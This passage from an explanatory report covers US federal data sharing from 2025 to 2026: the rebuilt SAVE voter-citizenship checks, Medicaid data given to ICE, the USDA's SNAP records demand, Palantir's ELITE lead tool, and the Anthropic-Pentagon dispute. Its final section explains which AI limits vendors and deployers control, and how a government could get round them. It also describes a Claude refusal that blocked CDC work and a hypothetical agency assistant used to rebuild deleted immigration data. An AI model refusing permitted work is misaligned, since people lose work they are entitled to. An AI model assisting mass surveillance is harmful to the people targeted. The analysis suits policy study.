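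Checking a whole voter list was impractical, though. Election offices seldom know a voter's alien registration number. Staff also had to enter each person separately. At two minutes a case, one clerk working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 17 years to check a million voters. Most people born in the United States have no immigration record, so a search for them would have found nothing. These were all practical obstacles that engineers could remove, not rules against checking voters.

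### What changed in 2025

On 25 March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give state and local officials free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. He also told Social Security to open its databases to election officials. The government wanted "a single, reliable source" for immigration status and citizenship nationwide, as quoted in the *Amended Complaint* (2026) of the League of Women Voters, a voting-rights group that sued over the rebuilt SAVE system. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) gives the fullest account of the rebuild.

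On 15 May, DHS and the Social Security Administration agreed by letter to match whatever users submitted through SAVE against the Numident. Until then, SAVE had no connection to Social Security's databases. DHS publicly launched the new version a week later.

Users could now search by name, birth date and either a full Social Security number or its last four digits, without starting from an alien registration number. If the Social Security Administration has the person's alien registration number on file, it returns that number with the other results. SAVE can then use it to search immigration records that the election office could not have reached with the details it held.

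With bulk uploads, officials no longer have to type in each person's details separately. They fill in a spreadsheet, give a reason such as voter verification, and upload the whole list. Law & Crime reported that the government later told the Supreme Court that SAVE had processed "millions of citizenship-verification requests every week". The 2024 total works out to about 475,000 a week.

The Numident also added citizens by birth to SAVE, which then covered almost anyone who has a Social Security number. Without them, a state could have uploaded its whole voter list but would have received blank replies for most of the people on it.

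The last change is that voter checks now give DHS identifying details to keep about native-born citizens. DHS previously had no file on most of them, so it could not have searched for them later. An election office needs to know only whether SAVE can confirm that a voter is a citizen, but Social Security sends DHS much more, including a citizenship code, the state or country of birth and whether the person has died. The D.C. Circuit notes that DHS also gets all nine digits of the Social Security number for its own records, even if the office supplied only four. The office can also download the results for its whole list as a single file, which puts another copy outside Social Security's control.

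### How SAVE flags a citizen

Consider an invented voter who got a Social Security number in 2009 as a permanent resident and became a citizen in 2016. She did not have to tell Social Security about the change unless she asked for a replacement card or claimed a benefit. Her record therefore still has code B, for a foreigner who may work. A check on her would run like this:

1. Her county uploads her name, birth date and the last four digits of her number.
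2. Social Security finds her record and returns code B.
3. If the record includes her alien registration number, SAVE searches the immigration files. It may find her naturalisation there and, after a manual review, confirm that she is a citizen.
4. If the record has no such number, the automated search ends. SAVE asks the county to resubmit her details with an immigration number, which the county probably does not have.
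5. The county has to contact her and ask for proof of citizenship.

Texas gave voters flagged by SAVE 30 days to reply before it cancelled their registration. Four naturalised citizens there swore that the state had questioned their citizenship because of SAVE, and some of them lost their registrations. Texas had also announced that it would refer people to its attorney general if SAVE marked them as noncitizens and they had voted.

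Both agencies knew about the weakness. DHS staff wrote in July and September 2025 that "shortfalls in data accuracy" in Social Security's citizenship data could cause false results. Social Security had cautioned that the data, though accurate for its own programmes, might be out of date for other uses. Naturalisation does not necessarily affect someone's benefits, so the agency had little reason to seek updates. According to the D.C. Circuit, one League member in Virginia tried and failed to correct the record before the November 2025 elections.

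In Travis County, Texas, an independent investigation found that 25 per cent of the voters whom SAVE had matched as noncitizens had already proved their citizenship. Sooknanan noted that Texas did not dispute this. The figure covers only flagged voters in one county, so it is not an error rate for SAVE as a whole. The county's true share of wrong matches may be higher, because some of the other flagged voters may have been citizens who had never had to prove their citizenship.

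The government stressed that only a small proportion of voters are naturalised citizens with outdated records. That can be true even when many of the flags are wrong. Suppose a county has a million voters, and SAVE correctly flags 300 noncitizens and wrongly flags 100 citizens. It is wrong about one voter in 10,000, but a quarter of the people who receive a letter are citizens.

DHS's other answer, in its *Reply in support of emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay* (2026), was that a SAVE response is not an opinion on anyone's citizenship. DHS requires SAVE users to contact the voter when the system does not confirm citizenship, and the state decides what to do next. This gives voters a chance to correct a mistake, but it also makes them responsible for fixing a record that Social Security never needed to keep current.

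### Notices five months late

Sooknanan's opinion lists eight Privacy Act notices that the government published for SAVE between 2001 and 2020. DHS did not publish a notice for the 2025 rebuild until 31 October, more than five months after the launch, and Social Security published its own on 12 November. By then the League and the Electronic Privacy Information Center had sued, and Sooknanan had held a hearing on their emergency request.

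At that hearing the government would not say whether the Act applied to the changes, but it conceded that if the Act did apply, the changes were large enough to need a notice. DHS's privacy assessments from July and September had already described the rebuilt system as "not in compliance". The agencies then invited comments on the system, which was already running, and made the notices effective immediately, except for the new routine uses, which had to wait 30 days.

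The public warning therefore came after states had begun to use the system. On 17 November, Sooknanan doubted that the system was lawful but declined to halt it because the plaintiffs had not yet shown irreparable harm (The Washington Times, 2025). Wrongly flagged voters later gave sworn statements that supported the case, which they could do only because the system had kept running.

### The judgment of 22 June 2026

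Sooknanan ruled for the plaintiffs seven months later and set aside the rebuilt system and both notices. This was a final judgment by the trial court, unlike the rulings in the tax cases. She relied partly on a section of the Social Security Act that makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential if officials obtained or maintained them under a law enacted since October 1990. In months of argument over the merits, the government never disputed that the new SAVE would break this rule if the rule applied. It argued instead that other statutes authorised the sharing.

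Sooknanan also found that the sharing violated the Privacy Act. She held that the agency must do more than publish a notice of a new routine use, because a new purpose is "compatible" with the original one only if the two meaningfully overlap. Social Security had collected citizenship data to decide who could work and who qualified for benefits, and she found no connection between that and checking voters. The government cited 1987 guidance from the White House budget office that treated any "necessary and proper" use as compatible, a test that would largely let the executive branch judge its own purposes.

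The government also argued that it had not collected Social Security numbers, because it issues them. Sooknanan answered that a number becomes part of a record once the agency files it with a person's name and other details. She also found the rebuild arbitrary.

DHS asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the judgment during its appeal and offered new arguments about the confidentiality section. On 4 September, two of the three judges refused, saying that the government had raised those arguments too late for emergency relief and that they did not look strong enough anyway. The judges added that states had managed their voter lists for decades without the new functions and could do so again during the appeal.

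Judge Gregory Katsas dissented, arguing that SAVE returns information about people the states have already identified and does not give states those people's Social Security numbers (Smith, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders*). That reasonably describes what an election office receives, but it does not resolve the objection to the earlier transfer, in which Social Security sends DHS the missing five digits. Both sides accepted that the confidentiality rule also covers transfers between federal agencies.

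### Whether Congress had already allowed it

The government's strongest argument throughout rested on a 1996 immigration law, 8 U.S.C. § 1373. Subsection (a) bars any government body or official from restricting another's exchange of information about anyone's citizenship or immigration status with the immigration authorities, "notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law". Subsection (c) requires those authorities to answer federal, state and local agencies that ask about a person's status. Texas argued in its *Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2026) that the plaintiffs were challenging information sharing that section 1373 requires, and that federal law also obliges states to keep accurate voter lists.

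A majority of the Supreme Court accepted the argument about section 1373 on 25 September, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). In an unsigned opinion, the majority agreed that the plaintiffs could probably sue, because a naturalised voter in Louisiana would likely have had to prove her citizenship again. But the justices found that the claims would probably fail. They reasoned that if nobody may restrict the exchange of information, Congress must have authorised it, because otherwise an official could obey section 1373 only by breaking a confidentiality law.

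Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan. She argued that section 1373 restrains officials and agencies, whereas the restriction here came from statutes passed by Congress. The majority called this distinction illusory because officials invoke a statute when they refuse a request. Jackson's reading is closer to the clause's wording, but the majority's governs while the case continues. The majority did not decide whether checking voters is compatible with the purpose for which Social Security collected the data. Under its reading of section 1373, the answer probably does not matter.

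The Second War Powers Act of 1942 used almost the same "notwithstanding" phrase to open census records, but Roosevelt's officials had to get Congress to pass it. The clause used for SAVE was already 29 years old in 2025, so the new leadership could rebuild the system without asking Congress. A legal review of a benefit system therefore has to look for old override clauses as well as the confidentiality rules they might override. It is still unclear how much the SAVE clause overrides. It covers information "regarding the citizenship or immigration status" of a person and does not mention addresses.

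The order came less than six weeks before the midterm elections. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before an election, but the Justice Department argued that states could still remove individuals the federal government had flagged (Knutson, 2026, *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*). The order suspends Sooknanan's judgment until the appeal and any later Supreme Court review are over. The Supreme Court's docket had no further entries by late November, and the D.C. Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the appeal.

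### Why the separation did not last

The agencies' files were kept separate partly on purpose. In the 1960s officials proposed a national data centre to pool many agencies' records, probably indexed by Social Security number. Public outcry and congressional hearings ended the plan and led to the Privacy Act. When Congress added the computer-matching rules in 1988, it stated that nothing in them authorised a national data bank or the direct linking of agencies' systems. But this wording did not prohibit either, so officials could still look for permission in another statute.

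Before 2025, Social Security had the citizenship codes, DHS had the immigration files and the states had the voter lists. This resembled architectural separation, because no single body held everything needed for a mass check of voters. But the files had no cryptographic protection that could have kept them from being linked. Social Security and DHS each held their data in readable form, and both answered to the president, who wanted the link. Only the states did not answer to him, and a state can still keep its voter list out of SAVE by not uploading it. Texas and Louisiana were among the states that chose to take part.

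The same link weakens a protection that a benefits agency might adopt. Suppose the invented agency had deleted immigration status from its files so that its AI assistant could not search by it. The agency would probably already have an agreement to use SAVE, since benefit offices are its original users. New leadership could have an administrator give the assistant a tool that uploads the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of all 2 million households, then joins the replies to the addresses on file. The resulting list would be crude, including naturalised citizens with old records and missing many people who have no Social Security number. But the agency would have refilled much of the deleted field without sending anyone a new form.

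The link may be harder to remove than it was to build. During the League's lawsuit, DHS settled a separate case with several states by promising them searches by Social Security number and bulk uploads. After Sooknanan set the rebuild aside, a federal judge in Florida enforced the settlement and ordered DHS to restore those functions for those states. That order is under appeal too. If it is upheld, a later administration that wants to disconnect the two agencies' records will first have to deal with states that hold a court-enforced promise of access.

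## Medicaid and food-aid records: one central copy against fifty custodians

States could keep their voter lists out of SAVE, but whether they could withhold benefit records depended on who held them. A federal agency already had a copy of every state's enrolment data for Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes. The states kept the records of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food aid. From 2025 the Trump administration sought both sets of records. Twenty-one states sued over both programmes in the same federal district court in California, which makes the two cases unusually easy to compare.

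### Why the health department had everyone's address

States decide who qualifies for Medicaid, but the federal government pays most of the cost. To oversee that spending, it requires states to send it enrolment and claims data. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the federal health department (HHS), keeps this data in a system called T-MSIS. T-MSIS holds the personal records of more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

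People without lawful status cannot enrol in ordinary Medicaid, but many are still in Medicaid records. As The Copper Courier explains, federal law requires every state to offer emergency Medicaid, which pays only for lifesaving care. Someone who once went to an emergency room can therefore have their address and immigration status on file with a federal agency they have never dealt with.

Until 2025, two policies kept this information from immigration enforcement. ICE had promised since at least 2013 not to use Medicaid data for that purpose, and CMS told patients on its website that it used their details only to run its health programmes. On 10 June 2025, HHS officials told CMS to transfer personal data, according to an Economic Policy Institute timeline. The states allege that some CMS staff objected. On 9 July, CMS and ICE signed an agreement giving ICE direct access to T-MSIS.

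According to Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), ICE mainly wanted current addresses for people in the country unlawfully, but CMS appeared to have given it "unfettered access" to all information about all Medicaid patients, including citizens.

### What the court blocked and then allowed

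That order, issued on 12 August 2025, barred HHS from sharing the suing states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement and barred Homeland Security from using the data it already had. Chhabria ruled on procedural grounds, because the agencies had dropped a policy that patients, hospitals and states relied on, without weighing the harm to Medicaid or considering whether to give ICE only the addresses it wanted. He saw nothing "categorically unlawful" in the sharing itself, and the injunction was to end 14 days after the agencies had made the decision properly.

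They announced in November that they had. On 29 December, in a second order with the same title, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the core of the new policy stand. Chhabria called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but found that they met a lenient standard. For the states that had sued, by then 22, CMS could now share these details with ICE:

- citizenship and immigration status
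- address
- phone number
- date of birth
- Medicaid ID

It could do so only for people "not lawfully residing in the United States". If CMS could not separate their details from those of citizens or lawful permanent residents, or from sensitive health records, it could not share them.

As with SAVE, the authority came from an old immigration statute, in this case 8 U.S.C. § 1360(b), which dates from 1952. It requires any federal department to make information in its records about the "identity and location of aliens" available to the immigration authorities on request. Chhabria held that this required CMS to comply. He found that health-privacy rules and the Privacy Act allow disclosure for law enforcement, and that the confidentiality section of the Social Security Act permits disclosure when another federal law provides for it.

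The first injunction delayed the sharing by nearly five months. It lapsed on 5 January 2026, and CMS sent ICE a new file two days later.

### A legal category with no matching field

The new file violated the December order. New Hampshire Public Radio's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that the file covered millions of people, including some in the country legally. A separate file on refugees in Minnesota included US citizens.

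Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed which records "not lawfully residing" covered. The California Attorney General's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) reproduces weeks of correspondence on the point. The states proposed a list of protected groups, including green-card holders, people with valid visas, refugees and asylum applicants. The government replied that even a green card was "not completely determinative", since its holder might be removable after committing a crime. On 20 February, six weeks after ICE received the file, the government's lawyer wrote that ICE was still working out how the "edge cases" fitted the judge's wording.

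The government also changed its account of what it had received. In February it told the states that ICE had based its requests on its own removal cases. In March it said that CMS had sent data on everyone whom T-MSIS showed as a non-citizen. The IRS had returned addresses only for people on ICE's list, whereas CMS sent a whole category and left ICE to filter it. An access rule can restrict a query to certain rows once someone has defined them, but here the agencies moved the data before settling the definition.

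At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement until Chhabria clarified his order, according to Adlin (2026), in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*. Chhabria formally paused the sharing in late May. Even so, more problems came out in July:

- ICE had passed the January file to Palantir, the data-analysis company that builds software for it.
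- CMS had sent ICE the same file a second time by mistake, while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit.
- ICE reported that it had deleted the second copy without using it. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the January one.

Alberto Briseno, an ICE section chief, told the court that he knew of no other copies, but that it was technically difficult to promise the agency had found "every possible variation of the file". ICE had sent the data to Palantir over a Microsoft Teams chat. When asked for proof of deletion, the government produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appeared to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset on the government's instruction.

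On 3 September 2026, Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of people with valid, unexpired visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was sceptical about ICE's access to data on two other groups who are in the country lawfully but temporarily: people with Temporary Protected Status and DACA recipients, who arrived as children and are shielded from deportation. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he ordered the two sides to agree on the injunction's proper scope. The government has asked for data on more people, potentially everyone without citizenship or some form of permanent status.

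None of this protects people in the 28 states that did not sue. A New York judge has also declined to block a wider HHS plan to share aid recipients' information with Homeland Security and other agencies. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that the judge found the nonprofits behind this first challenge had not shown irreparable harm.

### ELITE

The Medicaid data matters more because ICE has software that can use addresses to generate leads. The Department of Homeland Security's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in its public list of AI systems, confirms that ICE bought this tool, called ELITE, from Palantir and has used it since 7 June 2025. According to the entry, commercial language models extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records and put them in a standard format. Officers then decide which of the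 resulting leads to pursue.

A model refusal would help little here, because the model's task is to copy an address out of a warrant, and the request may not show what officers will do with the address. The department first presumed that ELITE, a system whose purpose is to find people, was "high-impact" AI. It then took the narrow view that ELITE was not, because the tool only supplies addresses and people make the enforcement decisions.

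The rest of what outsiders know comes mostly from a leak and testimony. In January 2026, 404 Media's *ELITE* reported that the tool fills a map with potential deportation targets, citing internal ICE material, procurement records and an official's sworn testimony. An officer can open a dossier on each person and see a "confidence score" for their current address. The outlet then published a version of the manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. According to a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the score is out of 100 and depends on where the address came from and how recent it is. The manual gives 98.95 and 77.25 as example scores. The possible address sources it lists include HHS, the immigration-benefits agency USCIS and CLEAR, probably a commercial database of that name.

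The passage gives no formula, but if recent addresses from reliable sources score higher, benefit records are likely to be valuable because people have a reason to keep them up to date.

Palantir and its critics disagree about what officers do with the map. In a 6 March letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Palantir (2026) wrote that ELITE finds the likely addresses of "specific individuals", such as people with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. It denied that the tool was meant to pick out places where many detainable people might live. It also denied building a master database, and wrote that other departments supply only "limited data" under formal agreements.

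EFF cites sworn testimony in Oregon that agents used ELITE to decide where to carry out sweeps. It also cites an instruction in the manual to switch off filters to "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset". The testimony comes from *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, a case described by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On 27 February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that ICE had probably made unlawful warrantless arrests. Biometric Update reports that he described officers "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived. Palantir's letter may accurately describe what the company designed the tool for, but the testimony is better evidence of how officers used it.

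The government has explained little beyond the inventory entry. Neither Homeland Security nor Palantir answered Fortune's (2026) questions about ELITE, and HHS did not respond to 404 Media.

**No one has confirmed whether any Medicaid address has appeared in ELITE.** EFF and Fortune both describe Medicaid as a source, but the quoted passage of the manual names only HHS, which also has other records with addresses, including some on refugees. The timing is consistent with Medicaid being a source, since ELITE went into use three days before HHS told CMS to transfer the data, and ICE then had about nine weeks before the first injunction. But the government told the states in February and March 2026 that ICE had not loaded the Medicaid data into any system its officers use. It was responding to questions about data that CMS sent after the December order, so its assurances may not cover what ICE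 obtained in the summer of 2025. ICE also transferred the January file to Palantir, but that doesn't show that anyone loaded it into ELITE.

In its letter, Palantir mentions an "indelible audit log" that covers everything on its platform "from data ingest onwards". Such a log could probably settle the question if someone outside ICE and Palantir could read it. But it would not have recorded a file sent over Teams, because the file had not yet entered the platform.

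### The demand for food-aid records

In SNAP, by contrast, each state decides who is eligible and keeps the applications, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion to Enforce* (2026). The Department of Agriculture, which oversees the programme, had collected only limited samples of cases to check for errors.

In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to obtain "unfettered access to comprehensive data" from all federally funded state programmes, including data in third-party databases. On 6 May the Department of Agriculture demanded the names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers of everyone who had applied for or received SNAP since January 2020, along with enough detail to work out how much each person had received in benefits.

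The department told the states to send the records through their payment processors, the contractors that run the cards recipients shop with. A few of these companies serve most of the country, so if they had complied directly, the department would have needed to deal only with them instead of 53 agencies. But the letter asked states to authorise the processors to release the data, so each state could still refuse.

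The department wanted to verify eligibility and find fraud, and it had a reasonable case that samples chosen by the states were a poor way to do so. The states objected less to audits than to what might happen to the data afterwards. In June the department had published a Privacy Act notice announcing uses that the court found went "well beyond" those the SNAP Act permits.

On 20 August 2025 the department warned governors that it would withhold money from any state that did not send the data within 30 days. California could lose up to $338 million for every quarter it refused, and Illinois up to $134 million. Judge Maxine Chesney issued a temporary order on 18 September, one day before the deadline, and an injunction on 15 October.

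The department tried again on 24 November with a demand that also covered citizenship or immigration status, income and assets. It relied on a part of the SNAP Act that opens state records to federal inspection, "subject to data and security protocols agreed to by the State agency and Secretary". When the states objected to the proposed protocols, the department revised them and gave the states two weeks to accept or face cuts.

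Chesney expanded the injunction on 26 February 2026. She read "subject to" as a condition, so the department has no right to a state's records until that state agrees to the protocols. A state may not refuse unreasonably, but these states had good reason, because the terms would have let the department pass data to bodies the Act does not allow to have it. The Act allows disclosure only to people who administer or enforce SNAP and other federally funded assistance programmes, and only for that work.

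Chesney rejected some of the states' arguments. She held that a right to "inspect" records includes a right to take copies, and that the department does not need a computer-matching agreement to collect the data, even though it intends to compare the data with other federal files later. If the department fixes its notice and its protocols, these states may still have to hand over everything.

The administration has also sued Michigan for its records. In October 2026, 17 months after the first letter, a judge there paused the case until the California court rules on the shared legal question, according to Law360's *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling*.

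### Who commands the custodian

In its November letter, the department mentioned other states that had already complied. Nevada was one of the states that sued, but Chesney denied it an injunction in September 2025 because it too had "fully complied" with the request. Nevada's attorney general, a Democrat, could sue, but the agency that held the files answered to a Republican governor.

Other states were divided in the same way. Vermont, which also had a Democratic attorney general and a Republican governor, joined the Medicaid lawsuit but not the one over SNAP. In Kentucky and Pennsylvania, where the attorneys general were Republicans, the Democratic governors sued over SNAP in their own names. These four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they fit the idea that whether a custodian refuses depends on who is in charge of it. Some governors share the aims of a new federal administration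 even though it does not command them.

Dispersed custody therefore protected only households in states that refused to transfer their records, and states split largely along political lines. It is much weaker in this respect than threshold decryption, because each state that complied handed over a complete and usable set of records on its own residents.

### Other explanations for the difference

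| | Medicaid | SNAP |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the records | CMS, with a copy from every state | State agencies and their payment contractors |
| Purpose the government gave | Immigration enforcement | Eligibility checks and fraud detection |
| What the suing states asked the court to stop | A transfer between federal departments | The demand and the loss of their funding |
| Law that mattered most | A 1952 duty to share federal records about aliens | The SNAP Act's limits on disclosure and its agreed protocols |
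| Result for the suing states | ICE got millions of records, and the court allows it some of the fields | Except for Nevada, the injunction protects them |

A court allowed Medicaid data to be used for deportation, which has nothing to do with health cover, but blocked the Agriculture Department from checking food-aid (SNAP) records for fraud, which is close to the reason states collected them. The stated purposes cannot easily explain this result, since they favored the Agriculture Department. However, the court blocked the use of SNAP data partly because the department had reserved the right to use the data in other ways.

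The difference in law explains more. Congress gave states a say over SNAP protocols, and Chhabria found no equivalent barrier for basic Medicaid data. Yet the states had argued that Medicaid law also restricts disclosure to purposes directly connected with running the programme, and this argument did not stop ICE from getting addresses. The legal difference also depends partly on custody, because the 1952 statute covers records "kept by any department or agency of the Government". Chhabria applied it to a federal copy, and its wording does not cover a file in a state office. If the Agriculture Department obtained the SNAP records, ICE could cite the same statute to ask for non-citizens' addresses, and a court would have to decide whether the limits in the SNAP Act still applied.

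Two different judges decided the cases, both at a preliminary stage, and other judges might have ruled differently. But whatever the law, who held the records mattered in practice. CMS could break a court order by sending the wrong file, and did so more than once. The Agriculture Department did not have California's applications, so it could not have leaked them by accident.

Courts have so far kept the states from losing money over their refusal. At the threatened rate, refusal would have cost California up to $1.35 billion a year, but the temporary order arrived before the first deadline passed. Nobody knows how many governors would have held out once the money stopped. The department has other ways to use funding as pressure. In December 2025 it attached conditions on immigration, gender and diversity to new grants. Higham's *20 States Win Right to Pursue Lawsuit Over Trump SNAP Benefit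 Rules* reports that a judge ruled on 16 November 2026 that a challenge by 20 states could proceed. A custodian that a successor cannot dismiss may still depend on that successor for money, and can then refuse only as long as it can afford the loss or a court prevents it.

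## Model refusals and vendor limits: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A federal agency cannot dismiss the company that supplies its AI model, but the government can stop using that company's products. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Defense Department use them for mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The dispute was about military systems, but the order also applied to the health department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which run some of the country's largest benefit programmes.

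### Four limits and who can change them

When people say that an AI model won't help with surveillance, they may mean any of four limits. The vendor can train the model to refuse, which changes its weights. The benefits agency, as the deployer, can write an instruction that its software sends to the model with every request. The vendor can run a filter, often a smaller model called a classifier, that scores requests or answers and blocks some of them. Finally, the contract can include a usage policy, which has no effect on what the model produces.

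| Limit | Who can change it if the vendor hosts the model | Who can change it if the government holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The vendor, by training a new version | The government, by retraining its copy |
| Deployer's instruction | The agency, in minutes | The agency, in minutes |
| Vendor's filter | The vendor | The government, which can run the model without it |
| Usage policy | Both parties by agreement, but the vendor can cut off an agency that breaks it | Both parties by agreement, but the vendor can only sue or withhold the next version |

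Hosting the model also gives the vendor a chance to notice misuse. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, which it attributed to China, for using ChatGPT to debug a tool that searched social media for human-rights protests. OpenAI could do this because the requests ran through its own servers.

National security agencies have used Claude Gov, the military's version of Claude, since March 2025 on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov's monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. The court therefore described the ban on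 mass surveillance as "purely contractual". If the Pentagon had broken the ban, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told the company.

### From "all lawful uses" to a federal ban

The disagreement became public in September 2025, when Semafor reported that Anthropic would not let law enforcement use its models for certain surveillance tasks. SiliconANGLE's commentary on the report, *Anthropic, surveillance and the next frontier of AI privacy* (2025), pointed out that an agency can buy access to a model and then use it in ways the vendor cannot see or audit.

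That autumn, while negotiating to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department had not previously treated these limits as a security problem. It had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

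In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He called its concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors and would never give any of them a veto over it. If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

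Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, Homeland Security blocked it at the firewall, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. The health department moved to disable it, and Veterans Affairs suspended access. Replacing a vendor may take a procurement round, but these agencies did not wait for one before dropping Anthropic.

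In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that the department's letter covered only the use of Claude in its own contracts, which was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

### The reasons on each side

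Anthropic gave a technical reason and a political one. Amodei told the department that the company's training and testing had not shown that Claude was safe for either use, and that Claude might collect more information about people than its user intended if used for surveillance. In its statement of 26 February, Anthropic also argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Its example was that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A clause allowing all lawful uses would let the government use Claude to analyze those records.

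The government held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

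The uncertainty had some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners so that it could use the model for its legitimate work. This is the part of the case most similar to a benefits office, because a trained refusal stopped a civilian agency, which needed the vendor's help to get past it. But the refusal was interfering with proper work, so the vendor had good reason to loosen it.

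### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic sued in California under one law and in Washington under the other. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court in March and ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI, had denied it a fair hearing, and had misused a 2010 law on supply chain risks. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The department first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no such access, the department said its real concern was that the company might supply a poisoned update.

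Lin did not order anyone to use Claude, and both sides agreed that the department could choose any AI vendor. She also rejected one of Anthropic's claims against the health and veterans' departments because they had taken only interim steps, and the law in question lets courts review only final decisions. If a benefits agency only suspends a vendor's model, the vendor may have little to challenge in court.

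The appeals court in Washington applied a different law and reached the opposite result. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against wartime needs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, two of three judges upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

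The majority did not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also did not matter that Anthropic had no access to a model after delivery, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Both courts' accounts of the technology can be true, since a vendor without access to the current model still has influence over a customer that will want the next one.

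Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion and deception, but not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading fits better with the other verbs in the definition, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". The majority's reading matters beyond the military because the 2018 law gives this power to agency heads generally. A new health secretary could try to use it against a model that refuses to search benefit files, but would have to find that excluding the model was necessary for national security.

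On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, but the court had not decided by 20 November. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, but the one under the 2010 law does not.

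### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI says the models run only in the cloud, with safety software that the company operates and updates, and that this lets it check independently that the department stays within its limits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, listed a ban on domestic mass surveillance among those limits and said the department agreed to it. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof of this.

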